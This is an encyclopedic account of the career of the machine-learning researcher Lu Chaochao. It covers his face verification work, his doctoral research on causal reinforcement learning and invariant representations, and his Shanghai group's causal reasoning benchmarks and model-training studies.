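# The career and research of Lu Chaochao

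## Education and early work on face recognition, to 2015

Lu Chaochao (陆超超) is a machine-learning researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, where he works on causal reasoning in AI models and on AI safety. He publishes as Chaochao Lu, with his family name last. He studied software engineering at Nanjing University and face recognition at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). He then took a doctorate in causal machine learning at Cambridge, jointly with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. Causal machine learning models what causes what, as well as which things occur together. By April 2025 he was "Lead of Safe AI" in Shanghai, according to *Chaochao LU* (2025), his biography on the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) website.

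### The causal vocabulary

Much of Lu's work since Hong Kong concerns the difference between causation and correlation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about that difference into a "ladder of causation" with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

Suppose an office worker drinks coffee in the evening whenever she has a deadline the next morning, and never otherwise. Worry about the deadline costs her an hour and a half of sleep, and the coffee costs her another half hour. Let D be 1 on deadline nights and 0 on others, let C be 1 if she drinks coffee and 0 if not, and let S be her hours of sleep. Then:

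C = D

S = 8 − 1.5 D − 0.5 C + U

U stands for everything else about the night, such as a barking dog, and averages zero. A structural causal model is a set of equations like this, each showing how a variable depends on its causes. Its graph here has arrows from deadline to coffee, from deadline to sleep, and from coffee to sleep.

On the rung of association, someone reads her diary and compares nights. She averages eight hours of sleep without coffee and six with it. Most of that two-hour gap comes from the deadline, which is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together even where neither affects the other. The hour and a half that the deadline adds is a spurious correlation, a statistical link that holds in the data at hand and breaks when conditions change. If she moves to a job without deadlines but keeps drinking evening coffee because she likes it, someone relying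 on the diary would predict six hours of sleep, but she will get seven and a half.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. For example, we could toss a coin each evening and give her coffee only if it lands heads. The coin replaces the equation C = D but leaves the equation for sleep unchanged. Over many nights, the gap shrinks to half an hour, which is the coffee's actual effect.

A counterfactual concerns a single case. Last Tuesday she had a deadline, drank coffee and slept five hours. How long would she have slept without the coffee? The equations give six hours for such a night, so U must have been −1 (the dog). Keeping the deadline and the dog but setting C to 0 gives 8 − 1.5 − 1 = 5.5 hours. No experiment can rerun that Tuesday, so the accuracy of this answer depends on the equations.

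Like ordinary machine learning, the methods in Lu's first papers learned only associations. But these papers already dealt with programs that do well on their training data and badly on other data, a problem computer vision researchers call dataset bias.

### Nanjing and Hong Kong

According to the *People / Alumni* page of CUHK's Multimedia Laboratory, Lu finished his bachelor's degree in 2012 and was an MPhil (research master's) student there from 2012 to 2015. The year he entered Nanjing is undocumented, but it would be 2008 if he took the four years that are normal for an engineering degree in China.

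His supervisor was Xiaoou Tang (also written Tang Xiao'ou), who had founded the laboratory in 2001. He also worked closely with two other faculty members, Chen Change Loy and Xiaogang Wang. In CUHK's profile of Tang, *An AI pioneer's unbreakable bond with CUHK* (2024), Wang recalls that Tang told the group in 2012, the year Lu arrived, to switch to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In October 2014 Tang, Wang and their colleague Dahua Lin founded the face-recognition company SenseTime.

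Tang also matters to Lu's later career. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *SenseTime founder Tang Xiao'ou passes away* (2023) records that he helped found Shanghai's city-level AI laboratories. He was director of Shanghai AI Laboratory when he died in December 2023. Other people on the Hong Kong alumni list co-authored papers with Lu in the 2020s. Jing Shao and Xingyu Zeng were doctoral students there from 2012 to 2016, and Yu Qiao was a postdoctoral fellow in 2006 and 2007.

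In February 2026, the *Chaochao Lu* page of dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed 24 conference papers, three of them about faces. *Face Recognition Using Face Patch Networks* (2013), written with Deli Zhao and Tang, compares faces using networks built from small patches of the image. *Learning the Face Prior for Bayesian Face Recognition* (2014), written with Tang, uses data to learn the prior, a Bayesian method's starting assumption about how faces vary. The third is GaussianFace, which Lu and Tang released in April 2014 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2015.

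### How GaussianFace works

A face verification program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Random guessing gets half of a balanced test right. The standard test in 2014 was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people, mostly public figures, in varied poses and lighting. In *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*, Lu and Tang (2014) gave two reasons why programs were still less accurate than people on LFW. Most programs were trained on a single collection of photographs, and their accuracy fell when the test photographs came from a different distribution. Most also had a structure fixed in advance, such as the number of layers in a neural network, that might not suit the data.

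The program first scales each face to 150 by 120 pixels and lines up the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. It then cuts the face into overlapping squares of 25 by 25 pixels and describes each square by its local binary patterns, a record of which pixels are brighter than their neighbours. This turns a pair of photographs into a long list of numbers.

The method then represents each pair as a point in a "latent" space with far fewer dimensions. For this step, Lu and Tang built on a 2007 model by Raquel Urtasun and Trevor Darrell. Its prior favours arrangements in which the same-person pairs are close together and far from the different-person pairs, as measured by the separation between the two groups divided by the spread within them.

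A Gaussian process then does the classifying. This is a method for learning a function without choosing its shape beforehand. It needs only a covariance function, or kernel, which sets how strongly the output at one point should resemble the output at another. The kernel in GaussianFace falls off with the distance between two points a and b:

k(a, b) = θ₀ exp(−½ Σₘ θₘ (aₘ − bₘ)²) + a constant + a noise term

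The program learns the values θ from the data, and each θₘ says how much dimension m counts. For a new pair of photographs the process yields an average score f and a variance σ², which is large where training examples are sparse. The probability that the two photographs show the same person is

p = Φ( f / √(1 + σ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. As σ² grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and p drifts towards one half. A pair unlike anything in the training data therefore gets an uncertain verdict, where many other classifiers would give a confident wrong one.

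What was new for face verification was the use of several source datasets at once. LFW was the target. The sources were:

- Multi-PIE, studio photographs of 337 people from 15 viewpoints under 19 lighting conditions
- MORPH, 55,000 photographs of more than 13,000 people aged 16 to 77
- about 40,000 web images of 3,261 people
- about 5,000 everyday photographs of 400 people

Lu and Tang collected the web images and everyday photographs themselves and kept them separate from LFW. From each source they drew 20,000 matched and 20,000 mismatched pairs. Training minimises

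L = −log p(Z, θ | X) − β M

Here X is the target data, Z the latent positions and θ the kernel values, which all the datasets share. M measures how much information the target model has in common with the source models, and β is its weight. By design, accuracy on the sources matters only as far as it helps with the target.

A Gaussian process requires a lot of computation because it compares every training example with every other. For 40,000 pairs from one source alone, the resulting matrix has 1.6 billion entries. Lu and Tang approximated it with a much smaller set of representative "anchor" points, but they reported that training still took a long time and a lot of memory.

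Lu and Tang used the model both as a classifier and as a feature extractor, which turns each pair of face images into a new description for another classifier to use. The table shows their accuracy on LFW, in per cent, as they added sources, and includes a conventional method of each kind for comparison.

| Method | No sources | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: support vector machine | 83.21 | 84.32 | 85.06 | 86.43 | 87.31 |
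| Classifier: GaussianFace | 86.25 | 88.24 | 90.01 | 92.22 | 93.73 |
| Features: Gaussian mixture model | 86.63 | 87.02 | 87.58 | 88.60 | 89.21 |
| Features: GaussianFace | 89.33 | 91.04 | 93.31 | 95.62 | 97.79 |

Feeding the extracted features into the GaussianFace classifier brought the figure to 98.52%.

Most of the improvement came from the extra data, but only in combination with GaussianFace. The same four sources raised its accuracy by more than eight points, compared with less than three for the Gaussian mixture features. Each new source added both 40,000 pairs and a new kind of photograph, and Lu and Tang added the sources in one fixed order, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety and how much from quantity. When they repeated the experiment with Multi-PIE and then MORPH as the target, accuracy again rose with every dataset they added.

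### What "surpassing human-level" meant

Kumar, Berg and colleagues measured the human score on LFW pairs in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (2009). People scored 97.53% when they saw only the cropped face. *DeepFace* (2014), a neural network system by Yaniv Taigman and colleagues, had the best published score for a program before GaussianFace, at 97.35%. The LFW test has 6,000 pairs, so the scores correspond to about 148 mistakes for people and 89 for GaussianFace.

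People who saw the whole photograph, where hair, neck and shoulders help, scored 99.20%, or about 48 mistakes, and were still ahead of the program. The cropped score is arguably the fairer comparison for a program that works from the face alone, but cropping puts people at a disadvantage, as Lu and Tang pointed out. The people in the test were also judging strangers, and people are best at recognising familiar faces, which they can do through large changes of light and angle. Lu and Tang concluded that beating the human score "may only be symbolically significant", which is much more modest than their title. CUHK's profile of Tang credits his team with the first algorithm, in 2014, to exceed "human recognition capabilities", but does not name the algorithm or mention the cropping.

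The test was also easier than it sounds, because LFW forms its mismatched pairs at random and most of them show two people who look nothing alike. Other researchers later built a variant, Fine-grained LFW, with 3,000 mismatched pairs of people who look alike, reasoning that a real impostor would choose someone they resembled. LFW's curators now warn on its home page that the collection has very few children, few people over 80, a small proportion of women, and few or no people from many ethnic groups. They add that a verification score is a poor guide to how well a system can pick one person out of a crowd, which is a different problem, and that they never meant the benchmark for vetting commercial products.

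By 2015, the best systems were close to the maximum score on the benchmark. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2015), a team that included Wang and Tang, reached 99.53% with DeepID3, a pair of very deep neural networks. The benchmark has a few wrong labels (its curators list seven in the matched test pairs), so scores could hardly go higher. Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015) reached 99.5%, then tried their system in a real security check and found "a clear gap" between its performance and that of people. Researchers moved on to harder tests, including some in which a system must pick out each face from among a million others.

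Face recognition researchers adopted deep networks, the approach Tang had chosen for the laboratory in 2012 and that GaussianFace was meant to improve on. Gaussian processes, which need much more computation as the data grow, were no longer competitive. Lu stayed interested in them for a time. On his student page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he described his main interest as combining Bayesian nonparametrics, the family of methods that includes Gaussian processes, with deep learning and causality.

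## Doctoral research in Cambridge and Tübingen, to 2022

Lu took his doctorate through the Cambridge-Tübingen PhD Fellowship, whose students have supervisors at both the University of Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. For example, according to another fellow's Cambridge page, that fellow's first year was in Cambridge, with one supervisor there and a second, Bernhard Schölkopf, in Tübingen.

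According to Lu's student page at the University of Cambridge, Zoubin Ghahramani and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato co-supervised him in the Machine Learning Group. Carl Edward Rasmussen, co-author of the standard textbook on Gaussian processes, advised him. In Tübingen, Schölkopf and Michael Hirsch supervised him.

His thesis, *Learning Causal Representations for Generalization and Adaptation*, is about causal representations, which are small sets of causal variables and their relations, extracted from raw data such as pixels. Cambridge's repository dates it 1 July 2022 and lists only Hernández-Lobato as advisor, while the Max Planck Institute's record gives October 2022.

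### From video to causality

Lu's first paper with his Tübingen supervisors was still about images. He wrote it with Hirsch and Schölkopf on video prediction, the task of guessing a video's next frames from the earlier ones, and dblp lists it under the computer vision conference CVPR in 2017. By December 2018 he was writing about confounders.

On his home page, as it stood in December 2025, he argues that machine learning needs causality because most methods build on statistics, which "significantly limits their applicability". Causal models hold up better when real-world data change, so he expects them to help with the open problems of making programs generalise and making them explainable. He also expects causal reasoning to be an indispensable part of artificial general intelligence.

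Lu also continued to work on images. In *Interpreting Spatially Infinite Generative Models*, Lu, Turner and colleagues (2020) explained mathematically why some networks can generate pictures of any size, and used the explanation to build a more efficient network for maps, panoramas and textures.

### Learning from records with a hidden confounder

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for the results of its actions. The agent usually learns by trial and error, but a hospital can't let a program experiment on patients. The program has to learn from records of what doctors did, and the doctors had reasons for their choices.

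Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings*, illustrated the problem with kidney stones. Here is their example with invented numbers:

| Recoveries | Treatment a | Treatment b |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Large stones | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| All patients | 74 of 100 (74%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

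Treatment a is better for small stones and better for large ones, yet b has more recoveries overall. Doctors mostly give a to patients with large stones, who are harder to cure. Stone size is a confounder, and the remedy is to average over it:

p(recovery | do(a)) = Σ p(recovery | a, size) p(size)

The "do" marks an intervention, in which every patient gets treatment a, regardless of what the doctor would have chosen. Half of these patients have large stones, so treatment a scores 80% and treatment b scores 70%.

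This calculation needs the stone sizes. Lu and his supervisors wanted to do the same when the records leave the confounder out. They used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few hidden variables and learns to rebuild the data from them. Their version has a variable z for the patient's condition at each step, and a variable u for a confounder that stays constant throughout, such as wealth, which can affect both the treatment a patient gets and the patient's general health. The expected reward for an action then comes from the same kind of average as before:

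p(reward | z, do(a)) = ∫ p(reward | z, a, u) p(u) du

The method does not average over z, because a good treatment policy, or rule for choosing actions, should respond to the patient's condition. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then learns a policy by using the fitted model as a simulator.

No real dataset came with a known right answer, so Lu and colleagues made their own from two simple control problems and a collection of handwritten digits. In the pendulum version, a binary confounder, standing for "rich" or "poor", affected both the chance of getting the better treatment and the reward. They trained the model on 140,000 sequences of five noisy images. It rebuilt the images more sharply than a model without the confounder, u, and its estimates of u fell into two clear clusters, although the starting assumption was a single bell curve. They also reported better policies than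 those from ordinary reinforcement learning. But these tests suited the method because there was only one confounder, it never changed within a sequence, and the recorded actions depended on nothing else. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that doctors' choices also depend on the patient's condition.

A more basic difficulty is that a variational autoencoder can fit the same records equally well with different hidden variables, and averaging over the wrong u gives the wrong answer. Proofs that the data determine the hidden variable existed only for special cases, such as when the confounder takes a few distinct values. Lu and his supervisors preferred the more flexible model and relied on their experiments. *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (2022) instead presents a method that reweights the records, with a proof that the result is unbiased, but the user must already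 know the causal graph.

*When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, a theoretical analysis from 2025, treats the policy that generated the data as the key factor in how much causal reasoning helps. An agent that experiments for itself can often find out what its actions cause by trying them.

### Estimating the effect of another treatment

Hospital records are also scarce, with only a few entries per patient, and patients respond differently to the same drug. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation* (2020) proposed supplementing the records with counterfactuals. Lu and Biwei Huang of Carnegie Mellon University contributed equally to the paper, and Huang's colleague Kun Zhang was a co-author.

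They assumed that a patient's next state follows from the current state S, the action A and a noise term U:

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ₊₁)

As in the coffee example, the method works out U and then changes the action, but here three neural networks must first learn the equation f from data. A generator predicts the next state from S, A and U, and an encoder infers S, A and U from the next state. A third network learns to tell the two kinds of result apart, and the first two train until it can't.

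Many different functions f fit the same data, but Lu and colleagues proved that they all give the same counterfactual if U is independent of the state and action, and if f always rises (or always falls) as U rises. Suppose a patient's blood pressure after a low dose is higher than that of 80% of patients who started in the same state and got the same dose. Then her blood pressure after a high dose would have been higher than that of 80% of such patients who got the high dose. Her rank is the same for both doses, and the ranks can be calculated from the data without knowing which f is right.

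The assumption about ranks is strong. If some unrecorded trait makes a patient respond unusually well to one drug and unusually badly to another, her rank under the first does not carry over to the second. Ranks also make sense only for a single number, such as blood pressure, but each patient in their experiment had 46 variables. The assumption that U is independent of the action also rules out hidden confounders. It fails if a doctor chooses a drug because of something that is missing from the records and also affects recovery, which was the problem studied in the 2018 paper.

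A second theorem is that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action, converges to the best possible values on the enlarged dataset if the true f is known and there are finitely many states and actions. The true f was unknown in the experiments and had to be estimated.

In the first experiment, the program had to balance a pole on a moving cart. It learned from 50 to 250 short trials with random pushes and could not practise further. Training on counterfactual data gave a higher reward than seven other methods at every dataset size, most clearly at the smallest. In a second version, gravity took five values, from Pluto's to Jupiter's. The program estimated a hidden factor for each trial, sorted the trials into groups and learned a policy for each group. These policies did best at all five values, though the other methods had to use a single policy throughout.

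The other experiment used records from 15,656 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The learned policy gave more vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and less intravenous fluid than the doctors did, and it had a higher estimated reward. Lu and colleagues wrote that the policy "is able to increase survival time", but the estimate came from the program's own model. They also conceded that they could not verify the true effect without a real-world experiment.

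The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that counterfactual methods like this one estimate the noise from a patient's record, which preserves what was particular to that patient. Ordinary simulators draw the noise from a fixed distribution, so they produce a random patient. Lu, Huang and Zhang returned to the idea with other colleagues in a 2024 AAAI conference paper.

### Coloured digits and invariant prediction

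Lu's most developed work on spurious correlations is a method called invariant Causal Representation Learning (iCaRL). Lu, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) and presented the paper under a new title at the ICLR conference in 2022. This work corresponds to the first part of his thesis.

One of their tests shows the problem well. Take pictures of handwritten digits and label them 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9. Flip a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Then colour each picture red or green according to its label, with some errors. The error rate is 20% in one set of training pictures, 10% in another and 90% in the test set. For every 1,000 pictures, the number of correct predictions is:

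| Predictor | Training set 1 | Training set 2 | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Colour only | 800 | 900 | 100 |

Across the two training sets combined, colour is right 85% of the time. A program that sees both clues does best in training by following colour whenever they disagree, but it then scores 10% on the test, far worse than guessing. Ordinary training came very close to these figures, scoring 84.88% on the training pictures and 10.45% on the test.

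The two training sets do offer evidence against relying on colour, because colour is more reliable in one than in the other while shape is equally reliable in both. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Martin Arjovsky and colleagues had used this idea to build a method that looks for features of the data for which a single classifier is the best one in every training environment. However, its guarantee for new environments covered only linear models. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski then showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that in the nonlinear case the method can fail catastrophically unless the test data resemble the training data, although it was meant for test data that differ.

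Lu and colleagues tried to get a nonlinear guarantee by finding the causes of the label first. Their method has three steps:

1. A variational autoencoder extracts hidden variables from the pictures, using the labels and the environment (which training set each picture came from).
2. Statistical tests pick out the variables that cause the label.
3. A classifier learns to predict the label from those variables alone. For a new picture, the program searches for the hidden variables that best reproduce it and gives the causal ones to the classifier.

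The first step faces the difficulty from 2018, that different hidden variables can fit the data equally well. Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues had shown in 2020 that extra information such as labels can remove this ambiguity, provided the hidden variables are independent of one another once the label and environment are known. But two causes of the same effect are usually not independent once the effect is known. For example, a fire or burnt toast can set off a smoke alarm. The two are unrelated, but once the alarm is ringing, learning that nobody has made toast makes a fire more likely.

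Lu and his co-authors therefore allowed such dependence. They assumed that the hidden variables X, given the label Y and environment E, have a distribution of the form

p(X | Y, E) = Q(X) / Z(Y, E) · exp[ T(X) · λ(Y, E) ]

Here Q is a fixed base function and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. T is a list of functions of X, some computed by a neural network that can capture dependence between the variables, and λ sets their weights for each label and environment. They proved that, with unlimited data, the method recovers the true variables, except that their order may change and each may be stretched or bent on its own scale, so shape and colour would not end up mixed in one variable.

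The second step uses the smoke-alarm effect as a test. If two variables become more dependent once the label is known, both are causes of it. Colour fails this test because it is an effect of the label. When Lu and colleagues changed a variable that their program had marked as a cause, the digit changed shape and kept its colour, while changing one marked as an effect altered only the colour.

The next table shows percentage accuracy on the digits and on pictures of clothes and shoes coloured the same way. The "game" methods are two variants of invariant risk minimization that Kartik Ahuja and colleagues developed.

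| Method | Digits, training | Digits, test | Clothes, training | Clothes, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.88 | 10.45 | 83.17 | 22.46 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 59.27 | 62.75 | 75.01 | 55.25 |
| Game, fixed features | 63.37 | 59.91 | 62.31 | 69.25 |
| Game, learned features | 63.97 | 49.06 | 68.96 | 70.19 |
| iCaRL | 70.56 | 68.75 | 74.96 | 73.61 |
| Ordinary training, grey pictures | 71.81 | 71.36 | 74.79 | 74.67 |

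No method can reliably score above 75% without using colour, so iCaRL's score was close to the limit. On VLCS, a benchmark of 10,729 photographs from four collections, it scored 81.8%, against 77.4% for ordinary training and 78.7% for the best of the other methods. This gain was much smaller than the one on the coloured pictures, but it still stands out because Lu's team used the same test procedure as a large 2020 comparison by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, which had suggested that ordinary training was about as good as the specialised methods.

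On artificial data, when the observations were a complicated function of the hidden variables, iCaRL had an average squared test error of 28, compared with 150 for invariant risk minimization and 221 for ordinary training. Replacing its autoencoder with a standard one raised the error to 1,175, which suggests that recovering the right variables matters a great deal. But when the function was linear, iCaRL had an error of about 1, while the two older methods had none.

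The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The relation between the causes and the label, and the way the hidden variables produce the picture, must be the same in every environment. Different hidden variables must produce different pictures, and there must be no other confounders.

The theorem in the 2021 version also requires the labels and environments to be varied enough, with at least 2n + 1 different combinations of the two for n hidden variables. The coloured pictures had two labels and two training environments, giving four combinations, but the program used ten hidden variables, which would require 21. So the good scores on those pictures are experimental evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

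The method is based on an idea that Lu set out on his blog in 2020 and called the Agnostic Hypothesis. Schölkopf and others had argued that a picture of a digit is an effect of its label, because the writer thinks of a three and then draws it. Arjovsky and colleagues had argued the reverse, because the people who label a dataset look at the picture first. Lu proposed that picture and label are both effects of hidden "nature variables", and that each of the earlier accounts is a special case. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, but it has a practical implication. If data are different views of the same hidden variables, more kinds of view should make those variables easier to find.

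### Adapting to new conditions

iCaRL looks for what stays the same. The second part of Lu's thesis applies the same idea to reinforcement learning and to imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert. The third part deals with what changes, and with how an agent can adjust to it quickly.

*AdaRL* (2021), by Huang, Fan Feng, Lu, Sara Magliacane and Zhang, presents a method for this. The program learns from several environments at once and separates what they share from a few numbers that differ between them. In the pole-balancing task, one of those numbers might describe gravity. The policy takes the numbers as input, so in a new environment the program only has to estimate them from a few samples and can then act without more training. The environments may differ in how they respond to actions, in what the program observes or in what earns a reward. Huang and her co-authors left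 transfer between different tasks, such as from one Atari game to another, for future work.

AdaRL and iCaRL appeared at ICLR in 2022. That year Huang, Lu, Zhang, Schölkopf, Hernández-Lobato and others also published a paper at ICML on which parts of its observations an agent needs to choose actions.

### Posts before Shanghai

There is no documented internship or research post between Lu's degrees, or between his doctorate and Shanghai AI Laboratory. SCAI's biography lists only his degrees and the laboratory. His papers on hidden confounders (2018), counterfactual data (2020) and iCaRL (2021) list only Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute as his affiliations.

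## Causal reasoning research in Shanghai, 2023 to 2026

Lu joined Shanghai AI Laboratory after finishing his thesis in 2022 and by May 2024, when *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) listed it as his affiliation. His first post there is undocumented, and his earliest known title is "Lead of Safe AI", which SCAI used in April 2025. The laboratory is one of the city-level AI institutes that Tang helped found. It does research and trains its own language models, the InternLM series.

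Lu's group publishes its code and data under the name OpenCausaLab. The group's regular authors have included Sirui Chen of Tongji University, Bo Peng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Meiqi Chen of Peking University and Shu Yu of Fudan University. The ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, lists five papers by Lu with Sirui Chen, four with Peng and three with Meiqi Chen.

Lu had worked in Cambridge and Tübingen on programs that learn causes from data. The Shanghai group first asked whether language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, could already reason about causes described to them.

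### CaLM and its successors

The group's first answer was CaLM, a benchmark of 126,334 questions in English and Chinese. It follows Pearl's ladder of causation but adds a "rung 0" for causal discovery, which means working out what causes what. The four rungs cover 21 kinds of problem. Some questions are in everyday language, some use abstract symbols, and some require a calculation.

Chen and colleagues tested 28 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The table shows percentage accuracy on five of the 21 problems. GPT-4's figures are averages over different prompts.

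| Rung | Problem | GPT-4 | Best model and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, discovery | Which of two events caused the other? | 79.1 | 83.0 |
| 1, association | Do two variables go together? | 59.1 | 68.0 |
| 2, intervention | How much does a treatment change the average outcome? | 54.8 | 92.8 |
| 3, counterfactual | How much did it change the outcome for those who got it? | 40.9 | 89.9 |
| 3, counterfactual | Would the outcome have happened without it? | 14.5 | 50.2 |

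Accuracy fell towards the top of the ladder, but the last three problems also require calculation, unlike the first two. GPT-4 averaged 76.9% on counterfactual questions in everyday language, so part of the apparent difficulty of the higher rungs comes from the arithmetic.

The nine prompts included the bare question and versions that added up to three solved examples, an instruction to reason step by step, or a challenge to the model's first answer. Solved examples with the reasoning written out helped most on the hard calculations and produced the three best scores at the bottom of the table. When a prompt challenged an answer, models were more likely to abandon a correct one than to fix a mistake.

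CaLM measures six things besides accuracy, including how much a model's score varies between prompts and whether the model keeps its answers when challenged. These results need careful interpretation, since some models appeared very robust on the hardest problems because they gave the same wrong answers whatever the prompt.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes into 12 types. Five concern the form of the answers, such as repetition or replying in the wrong language. The other seven concern their content, and include arithmetic slips, contradictions and "causal hallucination", or mistaking correlation for causation. They found that 26 of the 28 models sometimes gave the same reply to different questions throughout a task.

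The group wrote about 90% of the datasets itself to reduce the risk that models had seen the questions in training. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that building these datasets from similar templates limits their variety. They also found that training a model on worked examples unrelated to causality hardly improved its causal reasoning, and suggested training on causal problems instead.

Two smaller benchmarks followed in June 2024. *CLEAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can read causal graphs. Its 2,808 questions cover 20 tasks, from counting nodes to deciding whether a graph allows someone to calculate a causal effect from observations. GPT-4 scored 60.5% and the five other models around 40%. Three models' scores varied by more than 35 percentage points depending on the form of the question, such as "yes or no" or "find all". Most models also often did better on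 a task than on the simpler task it was supposed to depend on, so they were probably not solving the problems the way a textbook would.

The other benchmark, *CELLO* (2024), whose first author is Meiqi Chen, has 14,094 questions about pictures of people and objects, with a causal graph for each scene. Ten models that accept both images and text did poorly on it, though a prompt that led them through the causal steps improved their results. In 2026, according to the ACL Anthology, members of the group followed this with CauSight, a model they trained on more than 32,000 annotated images to draw such graphs.

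### Training a model to calculate causal effects

By 2026 the group had moved from measuring causal reasoning in language models to training models to do it. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model further training on causal problems. The trained model scored 93.5% on a reduced version of CaLM, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 57.0% for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

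The reduced version covers seven quantities that a model must calculate, two of which the coffee example can illustrate. A deadline shortens the office worker's sleep by two hours in total. The half hour she loses because the deadline makes her drink coffee is the "natural indirect effect", and the other hour and a half is the "natural direct effect".

Training used a dataset called CauGym (CausalGym in the published abstract). To make a problem, a program draws a random causal graph with ten variables, each of which can be 0 or 1. It gives them sensible names, sensible names with random relations, or meaningless four-letter names. It then chooses an equation for each variable X:

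P(X = 1) = sigmoid(b + w₁ × first cause + w₂ × second cause + …)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The program picks b and the weights w at random, keeping the signs consistent with the relations it has assigned. Finally, it samples from the equations to estimate the probabilities and fills in a template with the question, the graph, the probabilities and the solution.

Junqi Chen and colleagues first gave the model a short round of training on worked solutions, which raised its score from 27.2% to 51.0%. They then compared five ways of continuing:

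- More worked solutions, for the model to imitate, brought it to 70.2%.
- DPO and KTO, which train on fixed collections of good and bad answers, reached 52.4% and 57.4%.
- PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own answers and earns a reward for the right result in the right format. They reached 92.1% and 93.5%.

They altered CaLM problems in five ways to test whether the model had only memorised the style of the questions. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged across PPO and GRPO.

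| Test | After the short first round | Worked solutions | PPO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 51 | 70 | 93 |
| Reworded | 47 | 62 | 86 |
| Reworded, without naming the quantity to calculate | 34 | 40 | 90 |
| Only problems with confounders to adjust for | 39 | 54 | 84 |
| Two useless facts added | 50 | 66 | 90 |
| Two necessary facts removed | 52 | 54 | 82 |

In the last test, the correct response was to report that something was missing. The third row is the most informative because a model that had only learned to match each named quantity to a formula should have failed there, as the model trained on worked solutions mostly did.

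Still, the same group made both the training data and the causal tests, copying CaLM's method of construction. None of the nine test sets was a causal benchmark made by another group. Three were mathematics tests, on which the GRPO model's average rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%.

Some of the gain probably came from the model learning which formula and answer format the benchmark requires. On one of the seven quantities, the probability that a treatment was necessary for an outcome, the short first round of imitation alone raised accuracy from 1.4% to 78.8%. So little training is unlikely to have taught the model that much about causation.

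The sample problem that Chen and colleagues print is further evidence of this. In an imaginary world, "appearance" is high 43.58% of the time when traffic congestion is low, and 5.11% of the time when congestion is high. The question is whether, in cases where congestion was low, high congestion would have made high appearance more likely. The chance would have fallen from 44% to 5%, so the answer should be no. The official answer is yes, because subtracting 5.11 from 43.58 gives a positive number.

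If CaLM's own questions share this convention, a model could lose marks for interpreting them correctly, and training on the official answers could raise its score. On this type of question, o3 scored 30% and the GRPO model scored 90%. The number of questions with this fault is unknown.

The problems also state the causal graph and the relevant probabilities, whereas the records in the problem Lu studied in 2018 left out the confounder. The 2026 result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a fairly small model to choose and apply causal formulas, but not that the model can work out what causes what in messy data. Chen and colleagues say they did not intend the model as a general-purpose system for causal inference.

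### Do image tools affect the answer?

The group has also used causal methods to study how AI models work. Some models can crop and enlarge part of a picture before they answer a question about it. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the content of the crop affects the answer.

In their causal graph, the model's request for a crop can affect the answer through the crop's contents, as intended, or directly, if the act of zooming in makes the model more confident in its existing prediction.

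They intervened at three levels. They turned the tool off, they replaced every crop in a run with a random piece of the same picture, and they replaced a single crop while keeping everything before it the same. For a single crop they measured the model's lead, meaning the probability it gave the right option minus the probability it gave the strongest wrong one. The value of the visual evidence is then

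lead after the real crop − lead after the random crop

The table gives results for three models on V*, a test of how well models see fine detail in pictures. The first three columns show accuracy in per cent, and the last two show the average change in the lead.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | All crops random | Change after a real crop | Change after a random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0.412 | 0.359 |
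| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 0.113 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 0.200 | 0.001 |

For DeepEyes, an irrelevant crop gave 87% of the benefit of a real one, and the tool did not improve its accuracy. The other two models did use the content of the crops. Their accuracy collapsed with random crops, but this overstates how much they relied on that content, because they often detected that the crop was wrong and requested another until they reached the limit. When Wang and colleagues forced them to answer, their accuracy was still well below normal.

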